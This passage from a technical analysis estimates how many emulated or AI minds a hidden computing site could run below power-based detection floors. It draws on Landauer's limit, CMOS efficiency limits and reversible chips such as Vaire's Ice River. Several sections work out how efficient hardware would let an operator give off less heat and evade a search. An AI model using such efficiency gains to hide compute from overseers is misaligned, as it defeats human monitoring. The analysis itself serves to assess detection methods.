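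Language models have a milder version of the problem. If a model has 100 billion parameters of one byte each, the chips must read 100 gigabytes from memory for every token, or 5 terabytes a second at 50 tokens a second. A single mind of this kind would therefore use more power than its arithmetic suggests. Several streams of tokens can share each read, so each mind would use less power if hundreds ran together on the same chips.

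An emulated person also needs a virtual body and environment. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing virtual environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations a second. They call this a minuscule fraction of the total computation, which is true for a heavy mind, but it could increase a reference mind's computation by half. Minds in the same environment could share some of this computation.

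Including the omitted factors would raise the watts per mind, so the table probably overstates how many minds of a given computing rate could hide. That is the safer error for a check meant to set an upper limit. However, choosing too high a computing rate would make the table's numbers too low.

### The brain's 20 watts

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a fiftieth of what the reference mind needs. Half a million devices that each ran a mind on 20 watts would fit under a 10 MW floor, and 5,000 would fit under 100 kW. This comparison does not depend on any estimate of operations per second, because it uses the power consumption of actual human brains.

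Brains prove that a physical system can run a mind on 20 watts, but as Sandberg and Bostrom note, whether people can build hardware that does the same is an open question. A brain keeps its memory and processing in the same place, while an ordinary computer spends energy moving data between them. A computer that emulates a brain must also calculate chemical and electrical processes that simply happen in living tissue. But 20 watts need not be the minimum, because brains evolved from living cells, which need energy just to stay alive.

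Engineers have built computers that work more like brains, with simulated neurons that use the processor only when they fire. One of the largest, Intel's Hala Point at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. About 90 such machines would match the number of neurons in a human brain, but matching Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^15 synapses would take nearly 8,000.

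Carlsmith also used the brain's power consumption to derive a ceiling on its computing rate. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat, so a brain using 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain performs at most that many operations a second. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain requires more, though he does not consider the argument airtight. If he is right, an emulation that needed 10^25 operations a second would use most of them to simulate biological detail that the brain's computing does not depend on.

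### How quickly the figures are changing

The watts needed per mind can fall within a single data centre. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site has 237 MW of computing equipment, equivalent to 199,000 H100s, or about 1,190 watts per H100-equivalent. It projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents at 395 MW, or about 440 watts each.

These averages mix old and new chips. Epoch AI assigns each building the same 79 MW for computing equipment, so comparing buildings shows the fall in watts per H100-equivalent more clearly. The first building, which opened in April 2024, holds about 40,000 H100-equivalents at nearly 2,000 watts each. The third, which Epoch AI estimates began operating in June 2026, adds 111,000 at about 710 watts each. For the fifth, in July 2028, Epoch AI projects 401,000 at about 200 watts each.

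The third building is the best available guide to 2026 hardware. Its 710 watts exclude cooling and other overheads. Multiplying by 1.4, the ratio Epoch AI normally uses for operators other than the largest cloud companies, gives almost exactly 1 kW per mind, so the baseline of 10,000 reference minds under 10 MW is about right for a site with chips this efficient. A site with older chips would hold fewer, and one with the fifth building's projected efficiency would hold about 36,000.

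From the first building to the third, the number of H100-equivalents per watt grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. This matches the general trend in chip performance per watt, but both rely on Epoch AI's data, so the match is not independent confirmation. The Omaha numbers are estimates, and the 2028 projection is even less certain because construction of the fourth and fifth buildings had not begun in May 2026.

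Brain emulations may benefit less from this trend than language models do. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak computing speed has grown about threefold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth and 1.4-fold for the connections between chips. These figures measure speed, not energy use, but they suggest that moving data will account for a growing share of the work. If a digital mind used most of its power to move data, its power needs would fall more slowly than the growth in H100-equivalents per watt implies. How long even arithmetic can keep getting more efficient depends on the minimum energy a chip must use to erase information.

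## Finding the lower limit for chips that erase information

Ordinary chips erase information whenever a program writes a new number over an old one, and the laws of thermodynamics require each erasure to give off some heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the smallest possible amount in 1961. His limit is far too low to help anyone find a hidden mind. But ordinary chips will first reach a second, much higher limit, which depends on how engineers build transistors and wires. This second limit determines how little power a hidden mind could use without reversible computing.

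### Deriving Landauer's limit

Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. If a system has W equally likely states, its entropy is k_B ln W, where ln is the natural logarithm and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) derives the limit for a memory that holds one bit.

Before the reset, the memory is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, so its entropy is k_B ln 2. After a reset to 0, only one state is possible and the entropy is zero. The memory has lost k_B ln 2 of entropy. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory lost. Surroundings at temperature T that absorb an amount of heat Q gain Q/T of entropy, which gives:

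Q / T ≥ k_B ln 2, and therefore Q ≥ k_B T ln 2

Landauer's limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit at 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room. The limit is proportional to absolute temperature and applies to every kind of memory. Physicists often express such small energies in units of k_B T, which is about 4.1 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature, roughly the energy of random thermal motion. In these units, Landauer's limit is 0.69 k_B T.

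Logic operations can erase bits too. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. Three different pairs of inputs produce a 0, so once the chip discards the inputs, nobody can tell from a 0 which pair produced it.

### What the limit leaves out

The limit applies only to steps that merge several possible states into fewer. A NOT gate merges no states, because its input can always be worked out from its output. Copying a bit onto a blank memory merges none either, because the two memories have two possible states before the copy (0 and blank, or 1 and blank) and two afterwards (both 0, or both 1). Moving data also leaves the number of possible states unchanged. Real chips give off plenty of heat when they copy and move data, but Landauer's argument sets no minimum for that heat.

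Erasing data can dissipate less energy than the full limit. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) explain in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* that the minimum depends on how the data relate to other stored data. A machine that still holds one copy of a bit can use it to return a second copy to blank, in principle without dissipating any energy. A circuit that resets every bit in the same way, without using the other copy, still dissipates at least the full limit.

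### Testing the limit with single particles

Nobody tested Landauer's principle directly for half a century, because the heat from erasing one bit is too small for any thermometer to measure. Physicists eventually found a way to calculate that heat by using the path of a single particle and the forces acting on it.

Bérut and colleagues published the first such test in 2012. They suspended a silica bead two micrometres across in water and switched a laser rapidly between two points about one micrometre apart. The bead could rest at either point, with the left representing 0 and the right 1. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser until thermal motion could carry the bead across the barrier between the points. They then moved the water cell so that drag pushed the bead to the left, and raised the barrier again.

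Bérut and colleagues repeated each version of the procedure a few hundred times. The average heat fell as they made the push longer, and a fitted curve levelled off at 0.72 k_B T, close to the predicted 0.69. The barrier was low enough that the bead ended up on the wrong side in some runs, so they averaged only the successful ones to approximate perfect erasure.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer avoided this problem in a second test, *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014). They tracked a 200-nanometre particle with a camera and pushed it with electrodes. A computer updated the push every hundredth of a second, so that the particle moved as if in a landscape with two valleys. They made the barrier between the valleys high enough to prevent accidental crossings. The average work, extrapolated to infinitely slow erasure, was 0.71 k_B T, with an uncertainty of 0.03.

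Jun and colleagues also ran a control in which they lowered and raised the barrier without tilting the landscape. The particle was then equally likely to finish in either valley, so the procedure erased nothing. The work came to 0.05 ± 0.03 k_B T. The minimum work therefore depended on whether the procedure erased a bit, even though the two procedures were very similar. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an electrical counterpart, in which experimenters moved charge across a resistor without erasing information and lost much less energy than k_B T ln 2.

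These figures cover only the work done on the particle and leave out the laser, camera and computer, which used vastly more energy. At the lower setting in the 2012 experiment, the 15-milliwatt laser beam delivered 0.15 joules in ten seconds, about 5 × 10^19 times Landauer's limit. The tests are good evidence for the physical law, but a power meter on the laboratory would have measured the power drawn by the whole apparatus.

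### Why faster erasure usually costs more

In both experiments, the heat approached the limit only when erasure was very slow. The reason is friction. The drag on a bead in water is proportional to its speed, so pushing it the same distance in half the time takes twice the force and releases twice as much frictional heat. The total is approximately:

heat per erasure = k_B T ln 2 + constant / duration

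For the bead, the fitted constant was about 8 k_B T seconds, so a ten-second push added about 0.8 k_B T, which is more than the limit.

Better control can reduce the constant but not remove it. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculated the least work needed when the experimenter can shape the forces on the particle at will:

Var(x) / (2Dτ) ≤ W_min / (k_B T) − ln 2 ≤ 2 Var(x) / (Dτ)

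Here W_min is the minimum average work, τ is the duration, Var(x) measures how widely the particle's position is spread across the two states, and D measures how fast the particle diffuses. The excess in earlier experiments was three to six times the minimum that Proesmans and colleagues found. Results for a bead do not carry over directly to a chip, because the constant in the formula is smaller for a memory whose two states are closer together or that moves between them more easily. Such a memory can erase much faster for the same heat.

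Some memories release more heat when they are erased more slowly, contrary to the usual rule. Processors keep the data they use most in static random-access memory (SRAM), which needs constant power to hold each bit. *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory* (Basile and Proesmans, 2024) used a computer model of a six-transistor SRAM cell and found that longer erasures released more heat because the cell kept using power throughout. The fastest erasures released about 4.7 k_B T, seven times Landauer's limit. Erasing ten times faster needed only about 0.07 volts more on one of the control wires. The model leaves out manufacturing differences between transistors and assumes very precise control, so it shows what is physically possible rather than what a factory could make. The result still suggests that speed alone need not keep chips far above the limit.

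### The dispute over the derivation

John Norton, a philosopher of physics, rejects the first step of the derivation. A memory is in one definite state, whether or not anyone knows which. Norton denies that assigning each of its two possible values a probability of one half adds thermodynamic entropy to the memory. If the memory never had that entropy, resetting it need not pass any to the surroundings. He maintains in *No-Go Result for the Thermodynamics of Computation* (2010) that every attempt to prove the principle has failed.

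Ladyman and Robertson (2013), in *Landauer Defended*, reply that if the principle were false, someone could build a machine that violated the second law. A single gas molecule in a box illustrates the idea. A device slides a partition into the middle of the box and records which half the molecule is in. The molecule then pushes the partition aside, doing up to k_B T ln 2 of work with heat from the room. The box is back in its original state, but the device still stores one bit. If the device could reset that bit using less than k_B T ln 2 of work, it could repeat the cycle forever and turn the room's heat into useful work.

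Norton disputes that proof as well, but he does not think computing can use less energy than Landauer supposed. In *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*, he argues that random thermal fluctuations prevent any molecular-scale process from finishing without creating entropy. In his example, making a step 20 times more likely to be complete than incomplete takes at least 3 k_B T of energy, more than four times Landauer's limit, even if the step erases nothing. The control experiment by Jun and colleagues does not refute this, because its measurements left out the energy that drove the apparatus.

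The dispute has since narrowed. Wayne Myrvold, another philosopher of physics, analysed the same fluctuations, and Myrvold and Norton (2023) state in a joint note that their conclusions about fluctuations and Landauer's principle are compatible. The dispute makes no practical difference to a search for ordinary chips, which use far more energy than either man's minimum. It could matter for reversible hardware, because a minimum energy use of 3 k_B T per step would limit how little heat the hardware could give off.

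### Using the limit as a minimum signal

Under Landauer's limit, a mind running on hardware that erases information must give off some heat. If each operation erases one bit, the reference mind of 10^15 operations a second must release at least 3 microwatts at room temperature. At that minimum, a site just under the 10 MW detection floor could hold more than three trillion such minds. The heavy mind, at 10^18 operations a second, would need at least 3 milliwatts, which is still too little for any search of buildings to find.

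The same guarantee is more useful in astronomy. In 2023 the astronomer Jason Wright analysed the waste heat of Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that surround a star and capture its light, including ones that use the energy to compute at Landauer's limit. A sphere that captures a star's entire output must eventually radiate all that energy away, however efficient its computers are, so greater efficiency gives its builders more computing for the same heat. The operator of a hidden site on Earth can instead use that efficiency to give off less heat.

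### Why real chips use so much more

Almost all processors use a design called CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor), which represents a 1 by charging a small piece of circuit and a 0 by discharging it. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, a paper on software that redesigns ordinary circuits to recover their energy, explains where the heat comes from. Charging a circuit of capacitance C to a voltage V wastes ½CV² in the transistor. Discharging it sends the other ½CV² to ground, where that energy also becomes heat. A full cycle therefore costs:

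heat per cycle = CV²

Switching more slowly does not reduce the energy lost per switch, because the supply applies its full voltage at once. Thornton puts the switching energy of CMOS at about a million times Landauer's limit, but he gives this figure as general background and did not measure it.

Other figures suggest that the gap depends on which parts of the circuit are counted. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, list 10^-16 to 10^-13 joules for switching one gate, which is 35,000 to 35 million times the limit. In 2014, Jun and colleagues gave about 1,000 k_B T for the lowest switching energies, which is about 1,400 times the limit. A figure for the smallest single device will be lower than one for a working gate and its wires.

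Wires account for much of the heat. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 × 10^-16 farads per micrometre, which has hardly changed in more than a decade. At 0.7 volts, charging and discharging one micrometre of wire uses about 10^-16 joules, or 34,000 times Landauer's limit. Moving data farther uses much more energy. In figures Ho and colleagues collected, reading one bit from a computer's main memory takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules, more than 30 times as much as a 16-bit arithmetic operation.

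Lowering the voltage can save energy because the heat rises with the square of the voltage. Going from 0.7 to 0.1 volts would cut CV² by a factor of 49. But a transistor at very low voltage does not switch off properly, so current leaks through it even when it is idle. Ho and colleagues cite a theoretical minimum of 36 millivolts for a working transistor, but consider it unrealistic for complex circuits. Some studies put the most efficient voltage near 0.2 volts, because below that the growing leakage outweighs the savings.

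Newer transistor shapes have greatly reduced leakage at normal voltages. With older transistors that leak 10 nanoamperes each, a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors would lose 520 watts while idle. With a leakage figure Ho and colleagues cite for the newer FinFET design, it would lose about a hundredth of a watt.

Chips also need a margin against errors. Thermal motion can flip a bit by carrying it over the energy barrier between 0 and 1, and the chance on each attempt is roughly e^(−E/k_BT), where E is the height of the barrier. If the barrier is only as high as Landauer's limit, the chance is one half. A chip with 80 billion transistors running at about a billion cycles a second has some 10^20 chances for such an error every second. Limiting errors to about one a second would take a barrier of about 46 k_BT, 66 times Landauer's limit. Ho and colleagues likewise allow one to two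 orders of magnitude for reliability.

The table compares these energies at room temperature. The second-to-last row is Ho and colleagues' estimate of the lowest energy CMOS could ever reach.

| Event | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing one bit at the limit | 2.9 × 10^-21 | 1 |
| Switching one transistor reliably, theoretical range | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 | 10 to 350 |
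| Switching one gate in a modern chip | 10^-16 to 10^-13 | 35,000 to 35 million |
| One 16-bit operation on an H100 | 7 × 10^-13 | 250 million |
| One 4-bit operation at the estimated CMOS limit | 2 × 10^-16 | 74,000 |
| Reading one bit from main memory | 5 × 10^-12 | 1.7 billion |

### How far ordinary chips can still improve

Ho and colleagues estimated the CMOS limit by adding the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging wires. For a processor that multiplies 4-bit numbers, they assumed that each operation switches between 30 and 3,000 transistors and charges the same number of wires. They also chose ranges for the energy per switch, the length and capacitance of the wires, and the voltage (0.1 to 0.6 volts). They then drew many random combinations of values from these ranges.

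The central result was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of digits, so a 16-bit operation needs about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That gives 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, compared with 1.4 × 10^12 for the H100. Ho and colleagues conclude that there is a 50% chance that progress will stop before efficiency improves about 207-fold. One standard deviation in their model is a factor of five in either direction, so a final gain of 40-fold or 1,000-fold would be unsurprising. They give Landauer's limit as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is k_B T without the factor of ln 2, but this error is too small to matter given such wide ranges.

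If every part of a facility became 200 times more energy-efficient, the reference mind's power would fall from 1 kW to about 5 watts, a quarter of what a human brain uses. Two million such minds would fit under the 10 MW floor, and 20,000 under 100 kW. A heavy mind would need about 5 kW, so a 10 MW site could hold 2,000 of them. The search would become much less effective even if nobody built a useful reversible computer.

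These numbers could be too low or too high. Ho and colleagues count the wires within the arithmetic unit but not the much longer ones to memory. A mind that constantly fetched data would need more than 5 watts if memory did not improve as fast as arithmetic. But they also note that 4-bit precision is in line with existing estimates for the brain. If a reference mind could run on 4-bit numbers, its arithmetic would take only 0.2 watts at the central estimate.

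At the recent growth rate of 1.6 times a year, a 200-fold gain in efficiency takes about 11 years, so ordinary chips would reach the limit around 2033, counting from the H100's release in 2022. The size of the final gain is very uncertain, but because growth compounds, this changes the date by only a few years. A 40-fold gain would take about 8 years and a 1,000-fold gain about 15. The growth rate affects the date more. Ho and colleagues cite research finding that the efficiency of graphics chips doubled every 2.7 years for a fixed 32-bit number format, and at that rate a 200-fold gain would take until about 2043. Progress would probably also slow as chips approached the limit.

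Once ordinary chips stop improving, the number of minds that can run below a given detection threshold also stops growing, unless programs become more efficient or operators switch to another kind of hardware. Better sensors would bring a lasting gain only once that number stops growing.

### Analog and thermodynamic chips

Ho and colleagues' estimate excludes analog chips and chips that compute inside their memory. These chips still erase information, so Landauer's limit applies to them, but they might use less energy than the best CMOS processor.

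An analog chip stores each number of a neural network as the electrical conductance of a tiny device. When the chip applies a voltage, the current through the device equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance, so the device performs a multiplication. The currents from many devices add up where their wires meet. The chip does not have to fetch the stored numbers from a separate memory, which removes one of the largest uses of energy in running a language model. But it has to convert its results back into digital form, and electrical noise makes them less precise.

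The measured gains so far are modest. In 2023, IBM researchers reported an analog speech-recognition chip that performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per second per watt. That is about four times the peak 8-bit efficiency of an H100, and ordinary chips would match it in about three years if their efficiency kept improving at recent rates. The chip had 35 million memory devices, so a model with 100 billion parameters would need nearly 3,000 such chips even at one device per parameter.

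Thermodynamic chips are designed for programs that need many random samples. A graphics chip calculates random-looking numbers with ordinary logic, while a thermodynamic chip gets its randomness from thermal noise in its circuits. In 2025, the American company Extropic analyzed a proposed system and estimated that it could match a graphics chip on a simple image-generation test with about 10,000 times less energy. Nobody had measured this saving on a complete machine. If it applied to a whole mind, the reference mind would need 0.1 watts, and 100 million such minds would fit under the 10 MW floor. With the gain that IBM measured, the reference mind would still need a hundred watts or more.

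## Judging reversible chips at room temperature

Adiabatic logic moves charge gradually and returns its energy to the power supply, which avoids most of the heat that ordinary chips release when they switch. It uses ordinary silicon transistors at room temperature, and engineers have built small test chips with it since the 1990s. Projections of its eventual energy savings reach a factor of 4,000, while the best-known recent test chip used about 30% less energy than a conventional equivalent. Much of the gap comes from differences in power supply quality, chip speed and which parts of the computer each figure leaves out.

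### Charging a capacitor slowly

A wire and the transistors it controls act as a small capacitor, which stores charge. An ordinary chip writes a 1 by connecting this capacitor through a transistor to a supply already at voltage V. This loses ½CV² as heat, where C is the capacitance. Lowering the transistor's resistance R doesn't reduce the loss, because a larger current then flows for a shorter time.

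The supply can instead start at zero and rise steadily to V over a time t. The capacitor's voltage then follows just behind the supply's, and only a small difference remains across the transistor. A charge of CV flows in time t, so the current is CV/t. The heat is the current squared, times the resistance, times the duration:

heat per ramp = (CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

The product RC is roughly the time the capacitor takes to respond to a change in the supply, and the formula holds when the ramp is much longer than that. The loss is then smaller than the ½CV² lost in sudden switching by a factor of t/(2RC), so a ramp ten times longer wastes a tenth as much energy.

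For example, suddenly charging a capacitance of 10^-15 farads to 1 volt loses 5 × 10^-16 joules. If the transistor's resistance is 10,000 ohms, RC is 10 picoseconds. Raising the voltage gradually over one nanosecond, 100 times RC, loses 10^-17 joules, 50 times less.

The charged capacitor still holds ½CV² of energy, which an ordinary chip would lose by discharging the capacitor to ground. In an adiabatic circuit, the supply ramps back down while the transistor is on, and the charge flows back into the supply with another small energy loss.

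### Two rules for the transistors

Ramping the supply helps only if the transistors never let charge move suddenly. Michael Frank (2021), in *Reversible Computing*, a talk given while he was at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, sets out the two main rules:

- Never turn a transistor on while there is a significant voltage across it, because charge would rush through.
- Never turn a transistor off while a significant current is flowing through it. Its resistance rises as it shuts, and the current heats it.

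Erasing information breaks the first rule. Suppose a capacitor holds either a 0 or a 1, and the chip must reset it to 0. Before a transistor connects the supply to the capacitor, the supply has to be at V if the capacitor holds a 1 and at zero if it holds a 0. The circuit can choose the right level only if another part of it still holds a copy of the value. Without a copy, the supply will sometimes be at the wrong level when the transistor connects them, and the stored energy can turn into heat all at once.

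Thornton explains that erasing information in adiabatic logic therefore takes a full CV² discharge, which is far more than the minimum set by Landauer's limit. This gives engineers a reason to avoid erasure even when their circuits operate well above that limit. Many circuits recover some energy but still erase information, which makes them only partly adiabatic.

In an online exchange, an experimenter who posts as colanderman estimated that the last step to full reversibility would save perhaps an extra 20%. Someone involved in the research replied that this could still be a large gain. If a partly adiabatic circuit saves 79% of the energy and a fully reversible one saves 99%, the reversible circuit loses 1% instead of 21%, which makes it 21 times more efficient.

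### The power clock and the resonator

The same rising and falling voltage, called a power clock, both powers an adiabatic chip and times its steps. The voltage has to stay flat for a while at the top and bottom of each cycle so that transistors can switch without breaking the rules of adiabatic switching, which makes its graph over time look like a row of trapezoids. A working circuit needs several of these clocks, typically two, four or eight, each slightly behind the last, so that one stage can hold its result while the next reads it.

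The power supply has to recover the energy the chip returns and supply it again on the next cycle. Most designs use a resonator, in which energy swings between the chip's capacitance and a coil of wire (an inductor). A simple resonator produces a smooth wave, so engineers need additional circuitry to flatten its peaks into trapezoids. The coil also loses some energy on every swing.

That loss limits the whole machine. The energy that the logic gives back is useful only if the resonator keeps it, so:

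largest possible gain = 1 / fraction of energy the resonator loses per cycle

A resonator that recovers 90% of its energy each cycle allows at most a tenfold gain, and one that recovers 99.9% allows at most a thousandfold gain. Engineers describe resonators by a quality factor, Q, which is 2π times the stored energy divided by the energy lost per cycle. A thousandfold gain requires a Q above 6,000.

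DeBenedictis (2026) points out in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* that about as much power flows into a reversible chip as into the ordinary chip it replaces. The saving appears only between the wall socket and the resonator that powers the chip. In his example, an ordinary chip one centimetre square uses 100 watts at 1 volt and a billion cycles a second. An equivalent reversible chip running at that speed would need a resonator that could deliver and take back roughly 10^-7 joules every nanosecond.

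### Why running slower eventually stops helping

The ramp formula suggests that a slow enough chip would waste almost nothing. Real transistors, however, leak a little current even when they are off, and a slower step gives them more time to leak. Thornton writes the loss per cycle as a sum of three terms:

loss ≈ (RC/t) × CV² + fixed residue + leakage power × t

The fixed residue comes from imperfect switching, such as a transistor that stops conducting before the capacitor reaches full voltage. Slowing the ramp reduces the resistive loss and increases the leakage loss. The total is smallest when those two losses are equal, and slowing the chip further increases the energy used per step.

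If the capacitor in the earlier example leaked 10 nanoamperes, the best ramp would last one nanosecond. The resistive and leakage losses would each be 10^-17 joules, and the saving over sudden charging would be 25-fold. If it leaked only one picoampere, the best ramp would last 100 nanoseconds and the saving would be 2,500-fold. Cutting the leakage 10,000-fold therefore increases the best saving 100-fold. The reply to colanderman gives the general rule that the largest possible saving is roughly the square root of the ratio of a transistor's on current to its off current.

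Modern FinFET transistors can leak less than a picoampere, so leakage alone does not rule out a gain in the thousands. But such a gain appears only when the circuit runs very slowly. If each cycle takes four ramps of 100 nanoseconds, the circuit completes 2.5 million cycles a second, while an ordinary AI chip completes more than a billion.

### What the Ice River chip showed

Vaire Computing, founded in London in 2021, has built the most prominent recent test of these ideas. Frank now works there. The company said initial tests showed a 50% energy saving, but Kahn (2025) reported in May 2025 that this figure came from simulations of the resonator and that nobody had independently verified it. The physical chips, called Ice River, were still on their way from the factory at the time.

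Vaire tested the chip that August. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Frank told Science News that Ice River was the first chip to combine reversible logic with a resonant power supply on the chip itself, and that neither can reuse a meaningful amount of energy without the other.

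Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises a report in the trade publication EE Times, gives more detailed figures. The chip used a 22-nanometre CMOS process, several generations behind the newest, and handled data at 500 million cycles a second. Vaire reported an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder circuit.

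Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor:

recovery factor = energy used by the logic / energy dissipated per cycle

An ordinary chip has a factor of 1, because all the energy it puts into the logic becomes heat. The share of energy saved is 1 − 1/factor, so the capacitor array's factor of 1.77 means a saving of 43.5%. The adder's factor of 1.41 means a saving of 29%, which agrees with the 30% in Science News. Both results fell short of the simulated saving of 50% (a factor of 2). The adder is the more relevant result for computing, because a capacitor array only stores and returns charge.

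The definition doesn't specify which parts of the chip count towards the energy dissipated. Quantum Zeitgeist describes a comparison of the power lost by the resonator with that lost by an ordinary square-wave driver with the same kind of load. If that is accurate, Vaire counted the resonator's losses, which are the most important to include. But the article is a weak source. It dates the announcement to March 2025, before the chips had been delivered, and one heading gives 1.77 as "177 Fold". It is also unclear from the article whether the measurement covered the control circuits that shape the wave and keep the resonator going.

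The baseline for Vaire's comparison is also unclear. Science News mentions a regular chip performing the same computation, but Quantum Zeitgeist's description could mean the same reversible adder driven in the ordinary way. The difference matters because reversible circuits need extra parts. If the reversible adder would use 1.5 times as much energy as a normal adder without any recovery, reducing that by a factor of 1.41 would still leave it using slightly more energy than the normal adder.

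Outside experts have welcomed the result but have not reproduced it. DeBenedictis told Science News that Vaire was much closer to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it, but still faced a challenge. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, found the energy recovery exciting but expected the technology to take a long time to become mainstream. Neither Science News nor Quantum Zeitgeist reports measurements by an independent laboratory.

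Vaire's second chip should give a better test. Hannah Earley, the company's co-founder and chief technology officer, said in Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* that the first chip's logic was deliberately simple because the team had concentrated on the resonator. She said the second would aim to compete with ordinary chips on performance, power and area. Vaire's website lists press coverage up to September 2026, but none of the headlines announces results from the second chip. One of the listed articles, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* from April 2026, still described the company's early silicon as a proof of concept.

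Ice River is therefore reasonable evidence that a small room-temperature circuit can recover more energy than its resonator wastes. The adder's gain of 1.41 would not greatly affect a search for hidden minds. Ordinary chips improve by a factor of 1.6 a year, so they gain as much in about nine months.

### What the 4,000-fold projection assumes

Vaire's supporters quote Frank's projection of a gain of up to 4,000 times more often than any other figure. Boing Boing's *Breakthrough in reversible computing technology promises to solve the computing industry's energy* (2025) quotes Earley as saying that the approach could reach that gain "in principle" over the next 10 to 15 years. The projection is for future machines, and Ice River's measured gain would have to grow almost 3,000-fold to match it.

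Colanderman doubted the figure, arguing that at the normal speeds of digital logic a ramp lasts only about ten times RC, which limits the gain to roughly tenfold whatever the manufacturing process. According to the reply, resistance does matter, but the loss keeps falling as the circuit slows down, until leakage takes over. The 4,000 was described in the reply as including "some benefits from scaling", which could cover both slower clocks and smaller transistors. The reply also stated that detailed circuit simulations had shown savings of about this size, and that the quality of the resonator limits the gain in practice. The two positions are compatible if a fast chip can gain about tenfold and only a much slower one can gain thousands.

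Simulations at Sandia support this reading. Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* describes a simple circuit in a 350-nanometre process, older than those of the late 1990s. A conventional version would have used more than 10^-14 joules per device per cycle, while the adiabatic one could use as little as 2 × 10^-18, about 5,000 times less. Frank's talk gives 3.7 × 10^-17 joules per transistor for the same process at a million cycles a second. If the simulations are comparable, the gain at that speed was only about 270-fold, and the circuit had to run more slowly to reach 5,000.

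The 5,000-fold gain also applies to individual devices. Once Sandia's researchers included the additional circuitry that reversible logic requires, they put the saving at more than 99%, so the gain could be as low as 100-fold. The simulation's baseline was also an old chip process. Sandia News estimates that the energy needed to switch the smallest transistors has fallen about 200-fold since 1997, so a modern conventional chip already has much of the gain that the simulation showed over its baseline.

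The resonator in these projections is also a design target. Frank invented a circuit at Sandia that should recover more than 99.9% of the signal energy, enough for a gain of 1,000. Ice River's adder saved 29%, while Boing Boing reports that Vaire expects 99.97% recovery from a planned resonator built from microscopic mechanical parts. Even if the logic lost no energy, that recovery rate would allow a gain of about 3,300, slightly below 4,000.

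### Obstacles to scaling up

DeBenedictis counts about a dozen research programmes that have made adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none led to a design complex enough to sell. He suspects an "infinite loop" in which funders keep paying for the same milestone because each new team treats the previous team's limitations as acceptable risks.

DeBenedictis thinks the main obstacle has been the inductor. A coil stores energy in a magnetic field that spreads into the space around it, so coils need room and interfere with their neighbours when packed closely. Coils made of ordinary metal also have resistance. He proposes kinetic inductors, which store energy in the motion of the charges and take up much less space. These inductors are superconducting, so they work only at low temperatures and would not help a chip at room temperature. He estimates that even with them,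 converting a top AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 would take hundreds of layers of inductor material.

The lack of design software is another obstacle. Engineers use automated tools to arrange the billions of transistors in ordinary chips, but they still lay out most adiabatic circuits by hand. Thornton looked for a tool that could convert an ordinary design into a reversible one while minimising energy and found none, so he wrote one. It checks that each change leaves the circuit's function intact, and accepts only changes that improve at least one of the two estimates it uses to compare designs without worsening the other. Optional extra passes improved 15 of 19 circuits that had not been used to develop the tool. The median energy with the best option was 91% of the tool's default result.

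This 9% improvement is relative to the tool's first attempt, so it doesn't measure an advantage over ordinary chips. The calculation also excludes the power clock's losses. The tool is still useful progress because designers can now estimate whether the energy recovered from a particular circuit outweighs the overhead of making it reversible.

Thornton identifies two of these drawbacks. Most adiabatic designs carry every signal on a pair of complementary wires, which roughly doubles the number of devices. They also charge every part of the circuit on every cycle, whereas an ordinary circuit uses switching energy only where a value changes. If a tenth of the values change in each cycle, the adiabatic circuit moves about ten times as much charge as an ordinary one and has to recover 90% of the energy to match the ordinary circuit's consumption. He expects the technology to suit repetitive calculations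 that keep the hardware constantly busy, and thinks an adiabatic general-purpose processor is unlikely.

### Trading heat for hardware

A slow chip does less work, so an owner who wants the same output needs more chips. The size of this trade follows from the ramp formula. While resistance causes most of the loss, the heat per operation is proportional to the speed of each device. If each device performs r operations a second, the heat per operation is a × r, where a is a constant for the technology. M devices together perform R = M × r operations a second, so their total power is:

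P = R × a × r = aR² / M

Doubling the number of devices while keeping total output the same halves the power. To cut the heat by a factor of 100, an owner needs 100 times as many devices, each running at a hundredth of the speed.

Earley gives the same relation in an interview with the science journalist Matt von Hippel (not the co-author of the satellite study) for *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (2025). Halving the clock speed cuts a chip's power to a quarter, so twice as many chips do the original work for half the power. Her interest in the relation predates Vaire. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, in 2022 she calculated precisely how the heat from a reversible computer depends on its speed, and found that the computer must always give off some heat.

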